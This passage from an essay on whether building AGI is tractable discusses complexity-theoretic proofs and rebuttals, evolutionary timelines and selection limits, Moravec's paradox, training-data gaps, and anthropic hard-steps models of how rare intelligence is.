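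A gain like this comes from tuning an existing method. The code trains the same kind of network on the same kind of data, only faster. A new method would let a system learn something it couldn't have learned before, or learn it from much less experience. Tuning still helps the search for new methods, since a 52-fold speed-up on every test allows 52 times as many tests. But the speed-up gives little evidence about whether agents would recognise a promising idea whose first results were poor. Disco57 is closer to a new method than anything in Anthropic's two trials, and gradient descent found it without a language model.

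### A proof that learning can't get there

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have proved that producing human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable. If they are right, no choice of primitives would help.

They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

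Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a new situation, written as n binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones a person might show in that situation. If 20 out of 100 behaviours would pass as human, guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and A only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complex, provided it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer's method is also allowed to fail on most attempts.

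Van Rooij and colleagues make other assumptions that are just as generous. They assume that the data contain no errors, that the engineer can use any existing or future learning method, and that a suitable program exists. They also grant that human cognition is a form of computation.

The proof starts from a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Someone receives random strings of binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which. If a fast learner of human behaviour existed, it could solve the puzzle:

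1. Give the learner the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh strings.
3. Repeat this several times. If any of the programs clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist, and otherwise it almost certainly doesn't.

If a version of P ≠ NP holds, Hirahara's result rules out a fast solution, so no such learner can exist. P ≠ NP is the unproven but widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but will be wrong in exponentially many situations.

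Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the mistake is in step 1. The engineer needs a learner that works on human behaviour, but the proof gives the learner arbitrary labelled strings. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people react to have the regularities of natural images. A learner that depends on such structure could fail on Hirahara's strings and still learn just as well from people. The proof therefore excludes only a learner that works on every possible source of data, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are unlearnable.

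Guerzhoy adds that every step in the proof would still follow if "AGI" were replaced with recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. Yet a neural network learned to classify those photographs in 2012, partly because its design suited pictures (an example of inductive bias).

Van Rooij and colleagues stress that human intelligence is general, since people can bring any belief to bear on any new problem. One might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour therefore includes the results of arbitrary algorithms, some of which are unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. With pen and paper they can do more, but then the intermediate steps could be part of the data, which may make learning easier. Being able to attempt any problem also doesn't mean being able to solve it. Humans can't solve Hirahara's puzzle efficiently,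 so a human-like system wouldn't have to either.

His reply refutes the proof but, as he says, doesn't show that AGI is learnable. Nobody has a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough to prove that AGI is learnable or that it isn't.

### Evolution and children as counterexamples

Children learn to behave like humans within a few years, from far less data than the imaginary engineer could collect. A defender of the proof can answer that a child starts with an inherited brain, so much of the work is already done. But natural selection produced that brain without anyone understanding it. Selection didn't strictly solve the engineer's problem either, because there were no examples of human behaviour to copy. Still, the fact that it produced the brain counts against the broader conclusion in *Reclaiming AI* that the creation of minds can't be automated.

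Evolution's extra time makes little difference if each extra binary digit of complexity doubles the number of trials a search needs. Five hundred million years of evolution is ten million times as long as fifty years of engineering, which is enough for only 23 more digits. Running a trillion times as many trials in parallel would add another 40. If engineers could handle situations that take 100 digits to describe, evolution could handle situations that take about 163, and real situations take far more.

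Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if a physical process on Earth produced humans, and producing them really is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an event, although any observers it produced would find it in their past, however rare it was. But his objection to the proof allows a less drastic explanation, which is that the problem evolution solved may never have been intractable, because animals live in environments with a lot of regular structure and a brain only has to suit those environments.

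## Why did evolution take so long, and does time measure difficulty?

A tractable problem can still take a very long time to solve. Nervous systems are only about 600 million years old, so no organism had neurons for most of the nearly four billion years that people often say evolution needed to produce human intelligence.

| Event | Years ago | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 3.5 to 4.2 billion | Fossil microbial mats (later date), genetic comparison (earlier date) |
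| Cells with a nucleus | at least 1.65 billion | Microscopic fossils |
| Animals | 575 to 800 million | Fossils (later date), genetic comparison (earlier date) |
| Neurons | about 600 million | Which living animals have them |
| Vertebrates | about 520 million | Fossil fish from southern China |
| Primates | 56 to 66 million | Teeth and bones, the oldest of them disputed |
| Split from chimpanzees | 6 to 7 million | Genetic comparison and fossils |
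| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco |

The dates from fossils are minimum ages, since a group can exist long before it leaves a fossil that somebody finds. The genetic dates assume a rate at which differences between species build up. The date for neurons is especially uncertain because nerve tissue hardly ever fossilises. A fossil relative of jellyfish from Charnwood Forest in England is about 560 million years old, and it probably had neurons, since living jellyfish do.

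If the history of nervous systems were compressed into eight hours, the human lineage would split from that of chimpanzees with about five minutes left (about 1 per cent of the time), and *Homo sapiens* would appear with 14 seconds left.

The three billion years before the first neuron have little bearing on AGI, because nobody has to evolve a cell in order to write a program. Hannun makes a similar point about simulating evolution. A simulation that starts with very simple organisms has to run for a long time, and one that starts late needs organisms that are too complicated to program. He looks for the starting point S that minimises

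C(S) + T(S)

where C is the complexity of the most advanced organism at that point and T is the time still to go until human intelligence, both scaled to be comparable. His answer is around the first large many-celled organisms. The complexity curve behind it is his own judgement, not a measurement.

### Opposite conclusions from the same dates

Brooks, the roboticist who disputed Sutton's bitter lesson, went through a similar timeline in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*. He noticed how little of it was left once animals could move around and react to their surroundings. He concluded that those abilities were the hard part, and that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple to add to them. He therefore built walking robots modelled on insects before attempting anything cleverer. (He put the first primates at 120 million years ago, about twice the age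 of the oldest fossils, but his argument only needs rough proportions.)

AI has not developed in that order. Language models were solving difficult mathematics problems before any robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, so machines did not need to master movement before they could reason. But the models learned from text written by people with bodies, and may have picked up from it some of what Brooks thought a machine would have to learn by moving about.

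Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, looks at the other end of the timeline. His argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from the energy the human brain uses. The brain takes a fifth of the body's energy, which is then unavailable for fighting infections. In a species close to equilibrium, an extra calorie should therefore help reproduction about as much in the brain as in the immune system. Suppose a mutation makes the same thinking possible with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should shrink and leave the saved energy for the rest of the body. Instead, brains in the human line grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that extra thinking kept bringing enough benefit to justify the energy it used, with no steep barrier on the way. The growth was also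 only fourfold, which counts against any theory that each gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is his explanation of why brains grew. He thinks that better algorithms made larger brains worth having. He argues that size alone can change quickly under selection, so a fourfold enlargement should have taken much less than five million years. The neuron counts discussed earlier suggest that enlargement explains more than he allows. Growth could also have been slow because food was scarce. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 that an ape with a human's body and neuron count would have to eat raw food for more than nine hours a day. Cooking would have provided enough energy for a large brain without any improvement in the brain's design. Yudkowsky also points out that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than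 ours, so the benefits of growth may have levelled off.

In an earlier essay, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guesses that the last step was so fast because one improvement in the human line led to another, and getting better at modelling other individuals also improved self-modelling. He calls the guess unoriginal. If so, the last 1 per cent was quick because it built on the 99 per cent before it.

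Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks the speed of this step tells us little about engineering. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, quotes his argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. What a chimpanzee has to do to leave offspring overlaps only slightly with science or technology. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at both, but selection would not have favoured them. When circumstances change, selection for a trait can go from almost nothing to strong, and the trait can then improve very fast. AI developers are always trying to make useful systems, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

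His argument also weakens the case that AGI must be hard to build. If selection for general intelligence was weak for most of the 600 million years, that period's length is poor evidence of how long a determined search would take.

Ngo finds the argument plausible but far from convincing. He gives a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only 30 per cent that AI researchers will keep pursuing every simple, powerful change to their systems. Researchers have missed such changes before, as when they neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons* (1969). He also doubts that anyone would have predicted the benefits of culture by looking at chimpanzees alone. Developers train systems on what they can measure, which may differ from what they want, so general intelligence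 could appear as a by-product, as it did in evolution.

### What sets the pace of evolution

A simplified calculation shows how badly waiting time can measure difficulty. Take a population of N apes and a single mutation that improves the brain. Each ape carries two copies of its genome, and u is the chance that the mutation appears in a given copy in one generation. Let s be the advantage it brings, so that s = 0.01 means 1 per cent more offspring. Most useful mutations disappear by bad luck while only a few animals carry them. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that the chance of escaping this is about 2s. The average wait for a mutation that will spread is therefore

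wait = 1 / (2N × u × 2s) generations

The table uses u = 10⁻⁸, roughly the human mutation rate for one letter of DNA, and 25 years per generation.

| Population | Advantage | Wait in generations | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 250,000 | 6.25 million |
| 10,000 | 10% | 25,000 | 625,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 2,500 | 62,500 |
| any size | none | 100 million | 2.5 billion |

In the last row, the mutation can spread only by chance, and the average wait is 1/u. Every row describes the same change to the same brain, but the waits differ by a factor of 40,000 because the rows differ in the number of apes and in how much the change helped them reproduce. In a species that breeds every year, every wait would be 25 times shorter.

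The mutation then has to spread, which takes about 2 ln(2N)/s generations. With 10,000 apes (N) and a 1 per cent advantage (s), that is about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years. Antibiotic resistance gives bacteria in a laboratory an advantage of far more than 1 per cent, yet it can still take hundreds of generations to become common, according to *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024). Yudkowsky points out that halving the advantage doubles the time a mutation needs to spread and halves its chance of spreading at all. He expects that the adaptation will not evolve if the advantage of each step falls a thousandfold.

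Selection also limits how much information a genome can gain per generation. Suppose couples have four children on average, half survive to reproduce, and genes alone decide which half. This selection provides at most one bit, like the answer to a yes-or-no question. If only one in k survives, the limit is log₂ k bits. Accidental deaths lower this limit because they remove good and bad genes alike.

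About 260,000 generations have passed since the split from chimpanzees. At one bit per generation, the human genome could have gained 260,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes, in that time. That is roughly 800 lines of code at nanochat's average line length. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 1995) uses a limit of this kind. After allowing for selection on the rest of the body, it concludes that the human brain differs from the chimpanzee's by at most 5 kilobytes of design information, which is less than the size of microgpt.

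This would strongly support the short-program claim, but the limit depends heavily on its assumptions. The physicist David MacKay showed that sexual reproduction can raise the limit greatly by combining good genes from different parents. In his model, the effects of genes simply add up and the fitter half of the population reproduces. A genome of G bits can then gain around √G bits per generation. For 100 million relevant bits, that is 10,000 bits per generation, and a limit that high rules out little. Real selection is messier than MacKay's model, so the true rate is probably lower, but nobody knows by how much.

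On either estimate, selection uses little of the information in an animal's life. A gorilla may live for forty years and solve thousands of small problems, but this benefits its genes only through the number of offspring it and its relatives leave. Backpropagation, by contrast, corrects every weight separately. The number of offspring is also only loosely related to intelligence. John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, had one child. Erdil gives the example that being good at communication brings little advantage when the rest of the species is bad at it.

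Evolution is also slow because each change has to help immediately, but that requirement is encouraging for engineers. Selection could not have assembled dozens of changes that were useless until all of them were in place. The route to the human brain must therefore have consisted largely of small improvements that worked on their own, although chance can also spread a few useless changes. There's no guarantee that engineers will see the same signs of progress, since a change that made an ape slightly better at keeping allies might do nothing for a benchmark score. Someone who copies a finished brain part by part may also find that nothing works until the last part is in place.

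Some of the delay may have had causes unrelated to brains. Large, active animals need oxygen, and many geologists think there was too little of it for most of Earth's history. Mammals stayed mostly small until an asteroid ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago.

### What evolution had that engineers don't

By a common rough estimate, ten quintillion (10¹⁹) insects are alive at any moment. Each is a trial of a slightly different genome in the real world, so nobody has to simulate the wind or a predator's behaviour. The trials also become harder as competitors improve. Evolution also didn't need anyone to write an evaluator, which AlphaEvolve's users have to do.

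Hannun points out that evolution took about a billion times as long as a child takes to become remarkably intelligent, and he thinks researchers should therefore put more computing into searching for designs. If we count only from the first neurons, the factor falls to roughly a hundred million. That is still enormous, but most of evolution's trials in that time were of worms, insects and fish, and separate species can't normally exchange good designs.

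The last step was a much smaller search. If the ancestral population averaged 100,000, the 260,000 generations since the split add up to 26 billion lives. A single run of AutoML-Zero tested trillions of programs. The comparison overstates AutoML-Zero's search, because its tests were tiny, whereas each life tested an animal that already had an ape's brain, over decades. Even so, an enormous number of trials can't explain the last 1 per cent. Anyone who thinks AGI needs a search as large as evolution's has to place most of the difficulty before the apes, as Brooks did.

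### Moravec's paradox

If evolutionary time measured difficulty, the oldest abilities should be the hardest for engineers to reproduce. Hans Moravec, another roboticist, made this argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers already played checkers as well as adults, but they couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old. He thought the sensory and motor parts of the brain contained a billion years of experience of the world (nearer 600 million, by the timeline above). He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and thought it was less than 100,000 years old. He believed reasoning seems hard only because people are not yet good at it, whereas everyone is so good at seeing and walking that they look easy.

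Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, turned this into a forecast in December 2024. In his view, a skill's age matters only if selection also favoured the skill strongly and better designs were available. Since the genome can't list the brain's wiring, he thinks selection improved how the brain learns, and that the brain should have better algorithms than AI for old and important skills. AI can make up for this by training on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

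Erdil also explains why intuition gets the order wrong. People judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than everyone else, but long natural selection for an ability removes such differences. The best marathon runners take about two hours, and an ordinary adult could walk the distance in about nine. But giving a beginner four or five times as long to think would not help much against a chess champion. Erdil suggests using the gap between the best and ordinary performers as a rough guide to what AI will automate first, provided the people compared have trained for equally long.

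By this reasoning, he expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science relatively early, along with software engineering, novels, music and parts of management. The work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons would come later. He didn't count all in-person jobs as physical, since teachers and pharmacists need little dexterity.

The forecast has done well so far. Less than two years after it was made, GPT-6 Astra had achieved a near-perfect score on FrontierMath and Claude Mythos Preview had sped up training code. Household robots were far behind. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid home robot, and planned to have human operators steer it remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

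In April 2025, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), he applied the paradox to cost. He wrote that computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research for a report. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on tasks closer to what brains do well. He reasoned that AI would then need at least as much computing to automate all remote work as the brains that do it now. He estimated that $10 trillion a year could buy 10²⁶ operations per second in 20 years, about ten times his figure for all human brains together. This was one reason for his median forecast of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work.

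The shrinking advantage may have another explanation. Developers first get a new ability to work by using a lot of computing, then reduce the amount it needs. A task that AI has only just mastered will therefore need a lot of computing compared with arithmetic, whether or not it is old in evolutionary terms. Erdil's figures all come from early 2025, so they can't separate the two explanations.

He also stretches the paradox beyond seeing and moving. A summary of a podcast with him, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, lists agency and common sense among the practical skills that remain difficult. This is reasonable, since any animal has to pursue goals in a changing world. But if every skill AI still lacks is counted as an old one, no evidence could disprove the paradox.

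### Narayanan's objections

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he writes that nobody has ever tested it. A test would require plotting how hard a sample of tasks is for people against how hard the same tasks are for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses or telling how bright a picture is. Others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts. AI researchers find neither kind interesting, so they mostly discuss tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other. Among those tasks, the ones that are hard for people tend strongly to be easy for AI, and vice versa, even if that pattern doesn't hold across all tasks.

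*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* reaches a similar but milder conclusion, that how hard tasks are for humans and how hard they are for machines are poorly aligned but not opposite.

This objection is effective against the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is less effective against Erdil's argument, because he compares jobs that people already do, and we can check whether AI replaces programmers before plumbers without sampling all possible tasks.

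Narayanan also objects to the evolutionary story. Moravec's examples of easy reasoning included STRIPS, a planning program from the 1970s that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well in small worlds with fixed rules and failed elsewhere, because open-ended reasoning requires common sense. Abstract reasoning may depend on everything that evolutionarily older brains do, rather than being a separate skill. He suggests that AI's limit may be the lack of a way to check answers. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that quickly.

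He goes further and calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth. The FrontierMath result makes that claim hard to defend for mathematics with checkable answers, though his own point about checking would lead us to expect the result. He is equally sceptical of confident predictions that robots will remain clumsy. People used computer vision as an example of the paradox until deep learning made it work around 2012. Most of the ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book, but computers were too slow for them.

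### Age or training data?

Far more text is available than recordings of skilled movement, so training data could explain much of the same pattern without reference to evolution. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 86,000 years to read the text that Meta used to train Llama 3. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, gave a similar figure in 2025 when he described a "100,000-year data gap" in robotics. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI reported that it had trained a robot model on 270,000 hours of real object handling, an unusually large collection. That is about 31 years, nearly 3,000 times less than the reading time for Llama 3's text. The hours are not equivalent, since a robot's cameras record far more raw data in an hour than a person reads, but much of that data is repetitive.

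In the best-known examples, an ability's evolutionary age and the amount of data available for it lead to the same prediction. Language evolved recently and has plenty of data, while handling objects is an old ability with little data. Other abilities are better for distinguishing between the two explanations.

| Ability | Age | Training data | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects by sight | Over 500 million years | Plentiful photographs | Matched people on a standard test by 2015 |
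| Walking on legs | Over 350 million years | Cheap to simulate | Robots walk and run outdoors |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | Tens of millions of years for grasping hands | Scarce and hard to simulate | Still unreliable in late 2025 |
| Mathematics and programming | Thousands of years at most | Plentiful, and programs can check answers | Near-perfect on some very hard tests in 2026 |
| Choosing and judging research | Hundreds of years in its modern form | Scarce, with no reliable checker | Researchers rejected both results in a small trial in 2026 |

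Engineers built machines that could see and walk before they built machines that could use hands skilfully, even though vision and walking evolved much earlier. An ability's evolutionary age alone therefore does not determine how hard it is to build. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in twenty, by having thousands of simulated copies practise at once on a single graphics processor. By April 2025, six humanoid robots had finished a half-marathon in Beijing. A simulator can reproduce a foot hitting the ground fairly well, but it is much worse at reproducing a hand sorting laundry, because the cloth folds and slips.

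The five abilities were hand-picked, so Narayanan's objection about selection could apply to them. The data explanation is also incomplete, because children learn to handle objects in a few years, without thousands of years of recordings. Data are a bottleneck only because today's learning algorithms need so much of them, and a child's brain may need so little because of evolution. If so, Moravec was right that old skills depend on highly refined machinery, but wrong to expect that engineers would have to match it. They can sometimes use a large enough collection of examples or a good simulator instead. In April 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence did this with a robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. The company trained it on only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, plus data from other kinds of robot and from the web. The robot still made mistakes,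 but it needed much less practice of its own than one would expect from the gap in the data.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about research, the most important case for AGI. Research is a very new skill, and Erdil notes that the best researchers are far better than typical ones, so its abstract parts should be among the first to be automated. He thought that paying people to produce data, or generating it artificially, would probably overcome the data shortage. A few months later, he was more cautious about a researcher's whole job, which he expected to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general because real workplaces are messy. The small trial by Kirgis and colleagues fits both statements, since its agents managed the engineering but not the judgement.

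## What can we infer from a history that had to produce us?

Every argument from evolutionary time depends on Earth's history being a fair sample of what natural selection can do. That history may be very unusual, because we could only have appeared on a planet where intelligence evolved. The bias that arises because observers can only collect evidence where observers exist is called an *observation selection effect*.

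*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two possibilities. In the first, good designs for intelligence are common, small improvements lead from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence appears on most planets with life. In the second, such designs are so rare that human-level intelligence appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars, so the second case would need a far larger universe to produce any intelligent life. But in both cases, every civilisation that studies its own past will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet.

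This is a problem for people who argue that engineers can soon do what blind evolution did. They assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck, and we can't infer that from our existence alone. It is equally a problem for people who measure the difficulty of producing intelligence by the 600 million years since the first neurons. If Earth was one lucky planet among 10^1000, that figure is far too low, just as a lottery winner's one ticket is a poor guide to how many tickets people usually have to buy to win.

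Most traits don't have this problem. Our existence doesn't depend on echolocation, so if it were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets like ours. Finding it on Earth should make that person consider the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

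### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people may conclude from their own existence. The two main rules give different answers in a thought experiment that Shulman and Bostrom use. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10; if tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is heads?

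Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You would certainly be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but would have only a 1 per cent chance of being there if it landed tails. If you then find that you are in one of those ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, so its probability is 100/101.

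Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so you start out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. Your room number then favours heads by the same factor, so you end up giving each a probability of 50 per cent.

The rules disagree by a much larger factor when applied to evolution. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, every member sees a history that led to intelligence, so under self-sampling this observation is no evidence about how hard the process was. Self-indication favors easy evolution by a factor of 10^1000 before any other evidence, because easy evolution produces that many times more observers like us. Even if all the other evidence favored hard evolution by a factor of a trillion trillion, someone who follows self-indication should be willing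 to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was not hard.

Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and we see no aliens. Both facts limit how easily it could have evolved. If it usually arose quickly, few civilisations would appear as late in their planet's history as ours did, and earlier ones might already have settled here. Under the self-indication assumption, intelligence could therefore be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as one in 10^1000.

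The rule would settle the matter in favour of the optimists, but it also leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. Anyone who gives even a tiny probability to an infinite universe full of observers like us must become certain of it without any astronomical evidence. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) add in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* that the rule would make it hard to reject a theory that every planet has vast numbers of copies on "other planes". Self-sampling has its own weakness, since nobody knows which observers belong in the reference class, but it at least allows the fossil record to affect the answer.

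### Hard steps as random points

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence appeared on Earth roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. The time intelligence takes to evolve has no obvious connection with how long a star lasts, so it would be surprising if the two were normally about the same. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should have appeared when Earth was younger. Carter concluded that it usually takes much longer than a star lasts, and that it appears only on the rare planets where, by luck, it evolves unusually fast.

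He suggested that the luck was concentrated in a few *hard steps*, evolutionary transitions that would each take, on average, much longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose intelligence requires n of these steps in a fixed order, and the planet is habitable for a time T. Once a step becomes possible, it has a small, constant chance of happening each year, λ₁ for the first step, λ₂ for the second and so on.

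1. Because the expected wait is so long, a step will probably still not have happened by the end of the window. It is therefore about as likely to happen in any one year as in any other.
2. The chance that the steps happen in n particular years is about λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ, whichever years those are, as long as they are in the right order.
3. Now discard all the planets where the sequence wasn't finished in time. On those that remain, every ordered set of dates is equally common. Throwing n darts at random at a line of length T gives the same pattern.
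4. The λs affect how many planets succeed, but not the dates on the ones that do.

The n points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, including the time before the first step and the time left over after the last. Each piece has the same average length:

average gap = T / (n + 1)

The chance that a particular gap is no longer than g is

1 − (1 − g/T)ⁿ

The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials and take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open on average. Most attempts fail, and we hear only about the successes. In a typical success, the two easy locks open quickly and the other three take about 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours, so we can't tell from the times which of those three is hardest. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would take 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average in the successful attempts.

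For Earth, the habitable window is about 5.5 billion years, with some 1.1 billion of them still to come.

| Hard steps | Average gap (million years) | Chance of finishing at least 1.1 billion years early | Chance that a given gap is at most 600 million years | Chance that a given gap is at most 6 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,750 | 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 917 | 33% | 44% | 0.5% |
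| 7 | 688 | 21% | 55% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 423 | 7% | 75% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 262 | 1% | 90% | 2.2% |

With a hundred hard steps, the chance of finishing so early would be about one in five billion. If the model is right, then, the human brain can't be the product of a long series of such lucky accidents. A few steps may have needed extraordinary luck, but ordinary evolution must have been able to do the rest.

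The last two columns cover the time since the first neurons and since the split from chimpanzees. With five hard steps, two consecutive ones would fall within 6 million years of each other only 0.5 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence against two hard steps in the human line since the split. It also counts against a single hard step that first became possible in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, because evolution would have had to complete it almost at once.

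But the step might have been possible for much longer. If any clever land vertebrate could have taken it, 300 million years may have passed before one ape did, and the chance of a gap that short is about 24 per cent. We would still find the step in our recent past, because a species that can ask the question appears soon after the last step it needs. Shulman and Bostrom claim only that at most one hard step has occurred since the split, so the final change from ape to human could still have been very hard. Even two hard steps would be unsurprising over the 600 million years since the first neurons.

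All these figures depend on the model's assumptions. The model gives each step a constant chance per year, which is unrealistic because populations and environments change. It also treats every step as permanent, although an asteroid could wipe out the only species that had taken one. If steps can be lost, successful planets would tend to be those that completed the vulnerable steps close together, before the next disaster. Shulman and Bostrom think the model would then underestimate the number of hard steps, though probably not by much.

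### Did Earth need any hard steps?

The number of hard steps inferred from the model has grown as estimates of how long Earth will stay habitable have fallen. Carter first thought there were one or two, when he expected the planet to stay habitable for billions more years. Climate models then reduced the time left to roughly a billion years, and he raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Others have suggested four, and one analysis found that the timing is compatible with up to twelve.

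Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the number of steps and estimated how long each should take. The steps were the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For each one, they started with a wide range of expected waits, up to 10¹⁹ years, and gave every order of magnitude the same probability. They then updated these probabilities using the fossil dates, correcting for the fact that observers exist only on planets where every step succeeded.

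After they included the dates, their version with life, complex cells and intelligence put about 94 per cent of the probability on rates that gave a planet like Earth less than one chance in a trillion of producing intelligence. It put only 0.2 per cent on rates that gave more than one chance in a hundred, down from 27 per cent before the dates were included.

These figures depend less on the dates than they appear to. The dates are strong evidence against short expected waits, since a step that usually takes a million years should not have taken a billion. But once the expected wait is much longer than Earth's lifetime, the fossils look the same whether it is a hundred billion years or 10¹⁹. The probability given to the most extreme waits therefore depends on the upper limit the researchers chose. If they had capped each step's expected wait at 40 billion years, they would have found a 10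 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than 10 per cent chance of evolving on Earth. They consider so low a cap unreasonable. Human language, for example, might have required a particular combination of mutations that were useless separately, although nobody has identified such a combination. If there were N of these mutations, each either present or absent, the chance of the right combination would be about 1 in 2ᴺ.

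The hard-step model also implies that if planets around red dwarfs stay habitable for as long as their stars last, most observers should live there in the distant future, and we don't. Red dwarfs are small stars that last about a trillion years, some 180 times as long as Earth's habitable window. The chance of completing n hard steps rises as the n-th power of the time available. With five hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable for a trillion years would have about 200 billion times Earth's chance, provided the steps' expected waits are even longer than that. Hanson, Martin and colleagues propose in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that expanding alien civilisations will occupy most of the room before such latecomers can evolve. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict instead that planets around red dwarfs will turn out to be unsuitable for complex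 life. Astronomers may be able to test this, and a habitable red dwarf planet would count against the hard-step model.

The geobiologist Daniel Mills and his colleagues doubt that Earth needed any hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) examines the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are about 840 million years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. Mills and his colleagues accept that this spacing fits the hard-step model, but the fit is less impressive than it looks, because random points are usually less regular. With five random points in 5.5 billion years, all four gaps between neighbours would exceed 500 million years only about 10 per cent of the time. Some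 proponents had also used even spacing to decide what counts as a hard step.

Carter said he could hardly think of a reason why intelligence should have been greatly delayed if it was easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues suggest that low oxygen could have delayed it. People can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere didn't reliably reach that until 400 to 420 million years ago. An open fire needs about 88 per cent of today's level. Humans could not have survived on Earth for the first nine-tenths of its history, however easy they were to evolve.

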